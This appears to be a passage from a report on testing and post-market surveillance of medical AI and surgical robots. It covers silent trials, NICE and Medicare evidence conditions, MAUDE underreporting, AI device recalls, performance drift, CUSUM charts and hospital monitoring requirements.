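Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts. As a result, some predictions may have been counted as correct because of the alerts themselves. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to decide who had sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched versions, so the bias was probably not large, but a silent trial before the first alert went live would have avoided it.

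The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, but it did find that many health care organizations were slow to switch to the new version. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organizations were still using the old version, three years after Epic had replaced it and four years after the first prominent outside study found that it performed poorly.

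### What a silent trial can find

*The silent trial* describes a program that predicts blocked kidneys in infants from images. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. They traced the failure to changes in the image format, the infants' ages and the side of the blocked kidney. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. Clinicians never saw the bad predictions, so no infant's care suffered.

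Silent trials also make warnings easier to score, because a hidden alert cannot prevent the event it predicts.

A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to the tool, however, and hospitals have no agreed method for running one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance and wide variation in how researchers define and report silent trials. A hospital that says it has run one may only have watched a dashboard for a week, so it should at least be able to say how many real cases the trial included.

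The number needed depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the tool's sensitivity:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *n* is the number of patients who have the condition, *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the acceptable error on either side. For a sensitivity of 90%, give or take 5 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 139 cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital will need about 6,950 patients to find that many.

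| Expected sensitivity | Acceptable error | True cases | Patients, if 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 139 | 6,950 |
| 90% | 10 points | 35 | 1,750 |
| 60% | 5 points | 369 | 18,450 |

A hospital that admits 50,000 patients a year would see 6,950 in about seven weeks, while one that admits 5,000 would take nearly 17 months. Because the number of cases varies by chance, the trial should run until it reaches 139 cases rather than end on a fixed date. Estimating false alarms requires almost no extra patients, since about 6,800 of the 6,950 do not have the condition. To get the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, the hospital would need about 69,500 patients in all.

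Staff also have to find the cases the tool missed. If they check only the patients it flagged, every case they find will be one it caught, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Checking a random sample of the other patients' records gives a fairer estimate, though sampling adds uncertainty and the sample may have to be large.

### Payment that depends on evidence

Hospitals will do more of this testing if their funding depends on it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices to use. In April 2025, NICE said the NHS could use five robotic systems for soft-tissue surgery, including the da Vinci, for three years if the companies arranged to collect evidence. The companies must report to NICE every year, and NICE can withdraw the recommendation if they don't meet these terms. NICE approved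 six orthopedic systems on similar terms, according to Healthcare Management's *Robotic surgery systems approved for NHS use*.

Although the FDA cleared the technology in 2000, much evidence is still missing, including data on surgeons' learning curves, complications, long-term outcomes and how much the robots are used. NICE left prostate removal out of the assessment because the robotic operation was already established practice in the NHS. That exception is understandable, but it means that the new conditions do not apply to the operation for which the NHS uses robots most.

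NICE is now taking a similar approach to AI. On October 23, 2026, it published draft guidance on software that highlights possible cancers on prostate MRI scans, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*. The NHS could use five products for two years while their makers collect evidence, and two others would need more research first, as pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* reports. The makers would have to show how accurate the products are in ordinary use and how they affect biopsies, waiting times, radiologists' work and patients' outcomes. The guidance was still a draft in early December.

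The comparison should be fairly easy to set up. A single radiologist usually reads each of these scans, according to NICE's *Final scope* (2026), so the natural comparator is one radiologist without the software. NICE is interested in the software partly because radiologists vary in accuracy, so it might help most in hospitals without a prostate specialist. Evidence from expert centers alone would not show any such benefit.

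Two years is long enough to count biopsies but too short to learn whether fewer men die of prostate cancer. Overdiagnosis is also a risk, because many prostate cancers never cause symptoms.

The threat to withdraw a product also becomes less believable as hospitals come to rely on it. In its guidance on robots, NICE tells hospitals negotiating the length of a contract to remember that its recommendation may change. This is good advice, because a hospital with a seven-year lease will lobby to keep the robot whatever the evidence shows.

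In the United States, Medicare has its own version, called coverage with evidence development. Under it, Medicare pays for certain treatments only if the patient takes part in an approved study or registry. In 2012 Medicare set this condition for artificial heart valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel, so hospitals that wanted payment had to enter their patients in a national registry.

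Making payment conditional on joining a study works only when there is a separate payment to withhold, as there was for the stroke alert software ContaCT. Medicare might have learned whether faster alerts left fewer people disabled if it had required hospitals to join a study in return for that payment. For software that comes with the record system, the hospital pays, so it would have to write the condition into its own contract.

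Regulators can stage permission as well as payment. In September 2026, a medical AI commission set up by the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, recommended that new models start under close supervision, like learner drivers with L-plates, and earn fuller authorization later, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The supervised stage could take place at hospitals that have shown they can manage AI safely, as HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains. The government has yet to respond.

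### Delay, small hospitals and who pays

People who call for more testing should admit that it delays useful tools and that patients are harmed by the delay. Suppose a program prevents serious harm in 4 of every 10,000 patients, as in the invented example of infection alerts in the section on AI trials. If a hospital with 50,000 patients a year holds the program back for a year, 20 patients will suffer serious harm that it would have prevented.

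But the delay can be much shorter than a year for most hospitals. Each hospital has to check a tool's accuracy for itself, while hospitals can learn from each other whether an accurate alert helps patients, at least if their staff work in similar ways. The first few hospitals would go through every stage, though half their clinicians would have the tool during the comparative study. Later hospitals could rely on the published trial and run only a short silent trial and a period of supervised use.

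Skipping tests also has drawbacks. Nurses who answer false sepsis alerts have less time for other patients, and a hospital that has adopted a weak tool may turn down a better one. The first Epic model and the kidney program are reasons to doubt that most tools work as well as their developers claim. If most did, skipping tests might still be the better choice.

Testing is hardest for small hospitals. One that admits 5,000 patients a year cannot spend 17 months on each product and may have nobody who can run a silent trial. Ten such hospitals could test the tool together and reach 6,950 patients in about seven weeks. The combined figure might hide one hospital where the tool fails, as the differences between Epic's sites suggest. Each hospital could therefore continue until it had 35 cases of its own, which would take about four months and estimate the tool's sensitivity there to within 10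 percentage points. That estimate would be imprecise, but it would reveal a large drop in performance like the one in the kidney program.

Developers should pay for external validation and silent trials, because they profit from the sale and can spread the cost over many customers. An independent team should do the analysis. Public money makes more sense for the comparative study, because its results help every hospital and a developer has reason to avoid it if the product might fail. England already combines company and public funding. NICE expects companies to arrange the evidence, while NHS England funded a pilot of one of the prostate products, Pi, at up to 15 hospitals, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025).

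Hospitals will still have to supply staff time, and it is easy to underestimate how much. According to HTN, the British commission wants contracts to state what the manufacturer and the hospital will each do, so that frontline staff do not end up with all the responsibility once a tool is in use.

### How much proof each tool needs

Testing should match the risk a product poses, so software that straightens scanned documents should not need a randomized trial. The Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* points to NICE's standards for digital health, which sort products by type and ask for evidence to match, as a model for regulating AI. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI likewise grades software by how severe its errors could be and how autonomously it operates. Whether an error can be reversed should count equally, because a mistake that can be corrected the next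 morning is much less serious than a permanent one.

A simple rule would be to ask about all three. If the answers are reassuring, local accuracy tests and a period of supervised use are enough. If there is one clear cause for concern, a comparative study is needed, which can use a quick measure if that measure is closely tied to patients' health. If there are two or more, a randomized trial is needed before wider use, and it should measure patients' health or something very close to it.

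| Tool | Severe harm if wrong | Acts without a clinician's check | Hard to reverse | Proof before routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts discharge summaries for sign-off | Sometimes | No | No | Accuracy tests and supervised use |
| Warns nurses about sepsis | Yes | No | Sometimes | Comparative study, starting with time to treatment |
| Replaces the second reader of mammograms | Yes | Partly | Yes | Randomized trial that counts missed cancers |
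| Changes insulin doses | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Randomized trial of patients' health |
| Cuts tissue during surgery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Randomized trial for each type of operation |

The same rule would have required a randomized trial of robotic surgery for cervical cancer. Autonomy was not a concern, because the surgeon controls the robot, but a relapse can kill the patient, and the operation cannot be repeated by another method. The rule would also have required a trial of robotic gallbladder removal, although that trial would probably have missed the extra bile duct injuries.

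Autonomy is the hardest of the three to judge from a product's description, since any developer can write that a clinician will review the output. A hospital can judge it better by watching staff use the software on a small scale under supervision. If staff approve nearly every suggestion within seconds, including wrong ones that the testers planted, the hospital should treat the software as if it acted alone and ask for the stronger evidence.

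Developers should not assess their own products either. HTN reports that manufacturers of many AI devices in the UK have declared them to be in the lowest risk class, which requires little more than registration, and that the commission concluded some of these devices may need more oversight before use.

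## Finding harm after a device is in use

Trials of a few hundred patients miss rare injuries, and no test can cover changes that happen after it ends. Post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of safety and performance data after a device goes on sale, is supposed to find what earlier tests missed. Surveillance of surgical robots in the United States depended mainly on somebody noticing an injury, connecting it with the robot and reporting it. Medical AI now relies on much the same system, although mistakes made by AI are harder to notice.

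### An injury that did not reach the FDA

In March 2009, Erin Izumi, a woman in her 30s from Tacoma, Washington, had robotic surgery for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows outside it. The operation took nearly 11 hours. Ten days later she was rushed to an emergency room, where doctors found tears in her colon and rectum. She spent five weeks in the hospital and needed a temporary colostomy, according to *New Concerns on Robotic Surgeries*, a New York Times article reposted by the National Center for Health Research.

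US rules require several parties to report such an injury.

- A hospital has ten working days after learning of it to tell the manufacturer. If the patient dies, the hospital must tell the FDA as well, under the regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 803.10*.
- The manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, normally within 30 days. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The limit is five working days for the most urgent problems, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.
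- Individual doctors and patients can report, but they don't have to.

The reporting rules cover injuries in which the device may have been a factor, even if the user made a mistake. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which receives several hundred thousand reports a year.

Nobody reported Izumi's injury in 2009. The hospital declined to comment to the newspaper. Intuitive said it learned of the injury only when she sued. The company disputed her claim and settled in 2012.

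A manufacturer can pass on only the injuries it is told about, and a bowel tear during robotic surgery can go unreported for several reasons. The surgeon may not notice the tear. The emergency doctors who later treat the patient may work at another hospital and not know that the first one used a robot. Staff who do know may regard the tear as a normal risk of the operation, or as the surgeon's fault, and so not report it as a problem with the machine.

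A report that is filed can still be useful. It lists the device, manufacturer, dates and category (death, injury, malfunction or other), with a short written account and often the manufacturer's comments. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) describes a chest operation in which an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error it could not recover from. The surgeon moved the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique, and the long operation that followed injured the patient. An engineer could learn from this account that the part needs replacing, and a hospital could learn that its teams need to practice for a breakdown.

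But the reports often omit basic facts. Nearly half of the reports Alemzadeh and colleagues examined did not identify the type of surgery, and almost a third of the death reports up to 2012 gave no cause.

### Missing and late reports

In 2013 Michol Cooper, Martin Makary and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared the FDA's MAUDE database with news stories and court records. The database held 245 reports of harm from the da Vinci from January 2000 to August 2012, including 71 deaths. They also found five cases with no FDA report and three with reports that were late or wrongly filed. In one of those three, a patient died in 2009 and the FDA received a report in 2010, two weeks after the Wall Street Journal described the case, according to KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?*.

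Makary, who became FDA commissioner in 2025, reasoned that if 60% of such severe cases went unreported, many milder ones must have too. In *Injuries Linked to Da Vinci Surgeries Underreported, Researchers Say*, Clark (2013) also quotes him on a Louisiana lawyer who had identified about 20 injured patients, nearly a tenth of the national total.

Underreporting was real, but the 60% figure is a poor measure of it. Five out of eight is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 90%, and cases that end up in court or the newspapers are not typical. Intuitive replied that it could report events only after it became aware of them, and invited the researchers to study underreporting in open and laparoscopic surgery too. That second point is fair, because a surgeon who tears a bowel with ordinary scissors is even less likely to report it to the FDA. MAUDE therefore cannot show whether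 the robot is more dangerous than the alternatives.

Researchers using the same database can get different totals. Alemzadeh and colleagues used software to read the written accounts and found 86 deaths and more than 400 injuries by the end of 2012. Their count ended four months later than Cooper's and was not limited to the da Vinci, but they also found injuries that reporters had filed under "malfunction" or "other".

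### Why reports jumped in 2013

The FDA received 3,697 reports about the da Vinci between January and early November 2013, compared with 1,595 in all of 2012, according to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal. These totals alone do not show that the robot had become more dangerous.

Much of the increase came from changes in reporting. Intuitive changed its reporting practices in 2012, mainly for broken instrument cables. Lawsuits, press coverage and an FDA inquiry then drew attention to the robot. According to CBS News' *FDA eyes increase in freak accidents during robotic surgeries*, some reports filed in 2013 described much older events, such as the death of a Chicago man after spleen surgery in 2007. Intuitive filed another report after reading about the patient in a newspaper.

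In July 2013 the FDA also sent Intuitive a warning letter for failing to report problems and corrections properly. The agency closed the matter in April 2014, according to MD+DI's *Are These Medical Devices Safe?*. The letter probably had some effect, although Makary said that the reporting law had "no teeth".

The number of reports in any year is the product of three things:

reports = operations × share of patients harmed × share of harms reported

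An invented example shows how misleading the total can be.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Patients harmed | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harms reported | 5% | 20% |
| Reports | 50 | 200 |

Reports have quadrupled even though the operation has become twice as safe, and MAUDE contains only the reports. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that the reports alone are not enough to calculate how often an event happens, partly because the database has no information on how often each device is used.

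Alemzadeh and colleagues took the missing number of operations from Intuitive's figures. They found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, during which American surgeons did more than 1.7 million robotic operations. Yearly reports had risen 32-fold since 2006 while yearly operations had risen tenfold, so reports per operation roughly tripled. When the researchers sorted deaths and injuries by the date of the operation instead of the date of the report, the rate was fairly steady from 2007 onward, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Two-thirds of the injury reports had arrived in 2013, so many of them must have concerned operations from earlier years.

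The number of operations also changes the comparison between specialties. Hysterectomies accounted for 43% of the reported injuries, which led the New York Times article to report that women were more likely to be harmed, but hysterectomy was also one of the robot's most common uses. Per operation, reported deaths were about nine times as frequent in chest and head and neck surgery as in gynecology, urology and general surgery combined. This difference does not show that the robot was at fault, since heart patients are more likely to die with or without robotic surgery.

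Dividing the number of reports by the number of operations does not correct for missing reports. MAUDE contained malfunction reports for about 0.5% of operations, while hospitals that published their own figures averaged 3%. If those hospitals were typical, about five in six malfunctions went unreported to MAUDE. The rate of reported injuries could therefore stay steady while the actual rate rose or fell, if the share of injuries reported changed in the opposite direction.

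### What registries and linked records add

A registry records every operation, including those that go well, so it gives the number of patients at risk. Linked records also connect the operation with what happens to the patient later, even at another hospital. A linked system would have had the dates of Izumi's operation and her emergency admission. It could have flagged any bowel injury within 30 days of robotic surgery, before anyone had decided whether the robot or the surgeon was to blame.

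Device reports are most likely to miss harm when the device works as designed. If a surgeon who is new to the robot cuts the wrong bile duct, the hospital may see no reason to file a device report, because nothing broke. By the end of 2013, MAUDE had 118 reports of any kind from robotic gallbladder operations. Researchers found the higher rate of bile duct injuries in Medicare claims, which include patients whether or not anyone has complained.

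Pennsylvania hospitals report safety events, not just suspected device problems, to a state authority. *Robotic-Assisted Surgery* counts 722 events involving the robot since 2005. Of these, 177 seriously harmed a patient, and ten patients died. Nearly all of the serious events were complications or errors. In MAUDE, the federal database, by contrast, three-quarters of the reports described malfunctions. A surgeon who read only MAUDE might worry about broken instruments and overlook everyday complications. Pennsylvania's figures do not give an event rate because the state did not count operations.

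Claims records have faults too. DuCoin (2026), in *Claims-Based Studies Underestimate Adoption of Robotic Surgery*, summarizes a check of nearly three million procedures in which billing codes identified only 58% of the robotic ones, though the figure was more than 80% for inpatients. The missed robotic procedures look like ordinary surgery in the data, which can make the two techniques seem more alike than they are.

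Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 robotic and 1,000 laparoscopic patients have complication rates of 6% and 3%. If the codes miss 420 of the robotic patients at random, those patients count as laparoscopic, and that group's rate appears to be 3.9%. The measured difference falls from 3 percentage points to 2.1. A registry in which surgeons or nurses record the technique avoids this problem, but it costs more, and hospitals with poor results may not join unless required to.

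Makary called for a national registry of robotic surgery in 2013, after more than a million people had already had robotic operations. He argued that surgeons could have learned within the first few years which operations the robot improved. That is too optimistic for outcomes that take years to appear, such as cancer recurrence, but a registry could have measured injuries and reoperations quickly.

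### Why AI errors are harder to notice

When a piece of a surgical instrument falls into a patient, the surgical team can see that something has gone wrong, but a missed diagnosis usually goes unnoticed at first. Suppose software fails to mark a small tumor and the radiologist also overlooks it. The patient is told the scan is clear, and another doctor finds the cancer 18 months later. That doctor may wonder whether the radiologist made a mistake but is unlikely to ask what the software displayed. By then, the hospital may not have kept the software's output, and the developer may have replaced that version of the software.

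Wrong advice is also easy to blame on the doctor who follows it. The record shows the doctor's decision, and the developer can say that a professional was supposed to check the recommendation.

A software error can also harm far more patients than one surgeon's bad habit, because hospitals across the country may run the same program. In a hypothetical example, 500 hospitals each see 100 patients a year with a certain disease, and an update raises the share of these patients that the software misses from 10% to 12%. Each hospital would have only two more missed patients a year, which nobody would notice, but the total across all the hospitals would be 1,000. Because they use the same program, the hospitals could pool their results and detect the problem far sooner than any of them could alone.

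Reports on AI mostly describe more obvious failures. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 MAUDE reports about devices with machine learning. In 82% of them, the problem involved the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Only 7% involved how people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to harm someone. Users are likely to report an image that fails to load because it interrupts their work, but a doctor who trusts a wrong answer may never discover the error and so never report it.

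Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices and found that AI may have contributed to the problem in about a quarter of them. Another third did not contain enough information to tell, partly because the reporting form was designed for physical products and the person filling it in may not know which functions of a device use AI. The database also contains little about software that the FDA does not regulate as a device. Researchers found the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model by testing it rather than by reading incident reports.

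### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls provide another record of problems. In the United States, a recall can mean removing a product from use or correcting it where it is, often with a software update. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarizes a study by Branden Lee and colleagues of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had been recalled, for a total of 182 recall events. The most common causes were wrong diagnoses or measurements, followed by software or equipment that was slow or stopped working. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorization.

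Early recalls suggest that some of these faults could have been found before sale. Lee and colleagues link them to 510(k) clearance, which does not require a test on patients, and many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. This explanation is plausible, especially for measurement errors. But a study on patients might not have revealed a software crash, and chance could explain the link that Ren and colleagues found between missing studies and recalls.

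The 94% of devices without a recall are not necessarily all safe. A company can correct only the faults it knows about, so a manufacturer that monitors its product closely may issue more recalls than one that does not. Hospitals should not treat the absence of recalls as proof that a device is accurate, particularly if few people use it.

### The TruDi navigation system

In February 2026, Reuters reported on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The manufacturer, Acclarent, added AI to it in 2021. Before then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterward it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had shown an instrument in the wrong place.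 Two patients had strokes after surgeons damaged a major artery, and both sued.

Johnson & Johnson owned Acclarent when Acclarent added the AI to TruDi. It referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024. Integra said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi in operations where something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to the injuries. Acclarent has denied the allegations in the lawsuits.

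The rise from eight reports to more than 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it has the same weakness as the da Vinci totals from 2013. If surgeons did about 13 times as many TruDi operations after the change as before it, the rate of reports would not have risen. Surgeons may also have reported problems more readily after hearing about the AI. Reuters acknowledged that the reports could not establish what part the AI played.

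Integra's reply does not settle the matter either, because evidence is lacking partly since so little is recorded. To find out whether AI made TruDi less safe, investigators would need to know how many operations surgeons did with each version, whether the AI functions were on, and how far the displayed position was from the real one. A manufacturer could design the system to save most of this automatically. TruDi is also one of the easier cases to investigate, since a punctured artery is obvious and happens while the device is in use.

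### Performance drift

An AI system can also become less accurate over time through performance drift, which is a change in accuracy caused by changes in patients, equipment, practice or the software itself. For example, a laboratory may switch to a test that gives slightly higher readings, so that a model trained on the old test classifies healthy people as ill. Doctors may also start ordering a scan earlier in a disease, when the signs are fainter and the model might miss them.

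In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) argues that the FDA's review was built for products that behave predictably, so checks before sale are necessary but not enough for AI. Coleman is particularly concerned about systems that keep updating themselves. Most authorized AI devices don't update themselves, but their performance can still drift, and the change control plans that manufacturers agree on with the FDA cover only planned updates.

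The COVID-19 pandemic caused drift very quickly. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was producing false alerts. The hospital had a committee that oversaw its AI and had the authority to respond. A hospital with nobody in that role might have left the alerts on for months.

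A hospital can check every day for some signs of drift, such as changes in the number of alerts, the ages of the patients and the share of missing test results, without knowing who was ill. If alerts double in a week, somebody should investigate. But alerts can also double because more people are sick, and accuracy can fall while the number of alerts stays the same. To measure accuracy, the hospital has to find out which patients had the disease.

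### A running score for missed cases

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart turns a series of results into a score that rises when performance gets worse. Factories have used it since the 1950s, and surgeons use it to follow complication rates. Suppose a program normally misses 10% of patients with an infection, and the hospital wants to know if the miss rate rises to 20%. Staff update the score each time they confirm an infection.

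- If the program missed it, they add 0.693, which is the natural logarithm of 0.20 ÷ 0.10.
- If the program caught it, they subtract 0.118, because the natural logarithm of 0.80 ÷ 0.90 is −0.118.
- If the score falls below zero, they reset it to zero.
- If it reaches 3, they investigate.

Each amount depends on how much more or less likely the result is at a 20% miss rate than at 10%. A miss is twice as likely at 20%, so it counts for much more than a hit, which is only slightly less likely. The floor prevents a long run of good results from hiding a later decline. The table shows an invented series with an unusual number of misses.

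| Confirmed infection | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | 0.693 |
| 3 | Caught | 0.575 |
| 4 | Missed | 1.268 |
| 5 | Missed | 1.961 |
| 6 | Caught | 1.843 |
| 7 | Missed | 2.536 |
| 8 | Missed | 3.229 (alarm) |

A real decline usually takes much longer to detect. At a miss rate of 20%, the score rises by an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.044, per infection. At that steady pace, it would reach 3 after roughly 70 infections. Because the score can't fall below its floor, the average is about 55, but detection can easily take much longer by chance, so 70 is a reasonable number to plan for. The program would miss about 14 of those 70 infections instead of the usual seven.

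At the normal miss rate of 10%, the score tends to fall back to zero, but it will still reach the limit of 3 by chance about once every 700 infections. Raising the limit to 5 would make false alarms much rarer, but detecting a real problem would take about 45 more infections. A hospital should choose a low limit if missed cases are very dangerous and an investigation is cheap.

The delay depends on how common the infection is and how many patients the hospital treats. If 2% of patients have it, a hospital with 50,000 patients a year will reach 70 infections in less than a month, while one with 5,000 will need more than eight months. Small hospitals can pool their results to detect a nationwide fault sooner, as they can in a silent trial, but each should also track its own results.

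The chart works only if somebody eventually learns whether the software was right about each patient. For a hospital infection this may take a few days. For breast cancer it can take two years, and by then the software the chart describes may no longer be in use.

Finding the missed cases also takes a lot of work. Suppose the large hospital's program catches 900 of the 1,000 infections there each year and also flags 5% of the uninfected patients. That leaves more than 46,000 unflagged patients, of whom only 100 have an infection. If staff review 1,000 of those records at random, they will find about two. Searching the records first for signs of trouble, such as a positive blood culture or a transfer to intensive care, is more efficient. Staff can then review a random sample to check for infections the search missed.

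Clinicians who see the AI's output can also bias estimates of its accuracy. If a radiologist accepts a wrong reading from the software and nobody checks further, the error counts as a correct answer. For diseases that develop slowly, a hospital can have another radiologist read a small sample of scans without the software. This gives an early, imperfect estimate of accuracy while the hospital waits for outcomes.

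### New monitoring schemes

In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices in real use and detect changes in their performance, according to Medical Device Network. AMIA, an association of specialists in health information, asked for continuous monitoring, data shared across institutions, and measures beyond accuracy, including patients' outcomes (*Washington Download*, 2025).

RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that manufacturers preferred to rely on the quality systems they already have to maintain, which cover complaints, defective products and corrections. Avoiding a second set of procedures for the same fault makes sense. But complaints come from people who have noticed something wrong, so a complaint system will miss many of the errors that make AI difficult to monitor.

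The FDA has since hired ECRI, the nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on December 3. In November, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate the devices over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

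*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the participating hospitals will form an advisory group and that ECRI will analyze 12 months of data, then publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment runs through March 2027, so a full year of data from every hospital is unlikely before 2028. At this stage the project resembles a pilot, although Yesil calls it a nationwide surveillance system. Hospitals that volunteer probably have more staff and better data than the average hospital, so their results may look better. The project could still provide what MAUDE lacks if it records how many patients each device was used on.

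ECRI also collects reports of individual AI errors. It has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972, and it added AI in 2026. Clinicians can report a wrong output even if someone caught it in time, and even if the FDA does not regulate the software. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. If it identifies a safety risk, it warns hospitals, manufacturers and regulators.

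Hospitals may send a confidential network reports that they would hesitate to send to the government. The network can reveal a new kind of failure quickly, because one well-described case may be enough. But like MAUDE, it can't reliably show how often failures occur.

ECRI's survey of 124 people, most of them managers responsible for quality or safety, suggests how incomplete the reports will be. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and may have attracted people who had seen errors, so these are poor estimates of how common errors are. The 35% who were unsure are better evidence that errors will go unreported, because noticing such problems is part of their job.

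Radiology is further ahead because the American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects the output of AI programs along with radiologists' reports and details of the scans. A hospital can see how often its radiologists disagree with a program and compare itself with other hospitals. If disagreement rises after the hospital buys a new scanner, the hospital has early warning of a possible problem, and the scanner is a likely cause. The registry also includes scans on which nothing went wrong, so it can be used to calculate how often problems occur.

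However, agreement with a radiologist is only a proxy for accuracy. If radiologists come to rely on the program, they will disagree with it less often even as they miss more cancers. The registry would be more informative if hospitals linked it to biopsy results and later diagnoses.

The college also has a recognition program for radiology departments, ARCH-AI, that works much like accreditation. A department has to set up a group to oversee its AI tools, keep a list of them, test them before use and monitor them afterward. Such requirements could spread good practice faster than federal rules, especially if insurers or hospital accreditors insisted on them. Because the program is voluntary, the departments that most need it may be the last to join. Inspectors should check the monitoring results, because an oversight group can meet every month without reviewing any missed cases.

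### A minimum monitoring system

Hospitals should be able to check, without a research team, whether their software still works. The following is a reasonable minimum for any AI tool that affects diagnosis or treatment.

| Requirement | What the hospital records | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version log | The date of every change to the software, its alert settings, and the scanners or tests that supply its data | Staff cannot connect a drop in accuracy with its cause |
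| Denominator | How many patients the tool assessed, how many it should have assessed but didn't, and how many it flagged | Ten errors could mean ten in 100 patients or ten in 100,000 |
| Confirmed results | The final diagnosis of flagged patients and of a sample of the others | Missed cases stay hidden |
| Subgroup results | Accuracy by age, sex, ethnic group, department and type of equipment | A good average hides a group for which the tool fails |
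| Named person | Who can switch off the tool at any hour, and who can allow it back on | Staff notice a problem but nobody acts |

The version log costs the least of these items and may be the most neglected. A supplier can change software remotely, so the hospital's contract should require advance notice of every change. If a product uses another company's language model, the log should include that model's version. The log should also save the output that the clinician saw, so that if a doctor finds a cancer 18 months late, the hospital can check what the software originally displayed.

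The denominator should include patients whom the tool skipped, such as those who develop sepsis before Epic's model can score them.

A hospital that compares an AI tool's results across 20 groups of patients will often find poor results in one group by chance, and a small hospital may have only three or four confirmed cases in a group. A hospital that finds a poor result should collect more cases, or ask other hospitals that use the same product, before it concludes that the tool is biased. If the possible harm is severe, it can stop using the tool for that group in the meantime.

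The named person needs the authority to act, and Schabacker advises hospitals to settle who has it before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding a single output, suspending the tool across a unit and bringing it back into use. The clinician at the bedside should be able to override an output at once. A senior clinician on duty should be able to suspend the tool without waiting for a committee or the supplier. Bringing it back can wait until someone, preferably a person who is not responsible for the project's success, has found the cause and tested the repair.

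The hospital should decide in advance what will trigger a suspension. For the infection program, it might investigate within two days if the CUSUM score reaches 3, and switch off the alerts immediately if an update stops them from appearing for some patients. Staff also need to know what to do without the tool. If the hospital no longer has a nurse who checks for infections, switching off the software could be more dangerous than leaving it on. Staff should therefore practice the shutdown, including at night, while the tool is still working well.

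These records take staff time, and a hospital with 30 AI tools cannot give them all the same attention. Software that tidies scanned documents needs only a version log and a way to report faults. For tools that decide who gets treated, much of the counting can be automated, and suppliers should build this into the product. People will still have to check the diagnoses. A hospital that cannot spare staff for this, even by sharing the work with others, should not use the tool for decisions in which a missed case could kill someone.
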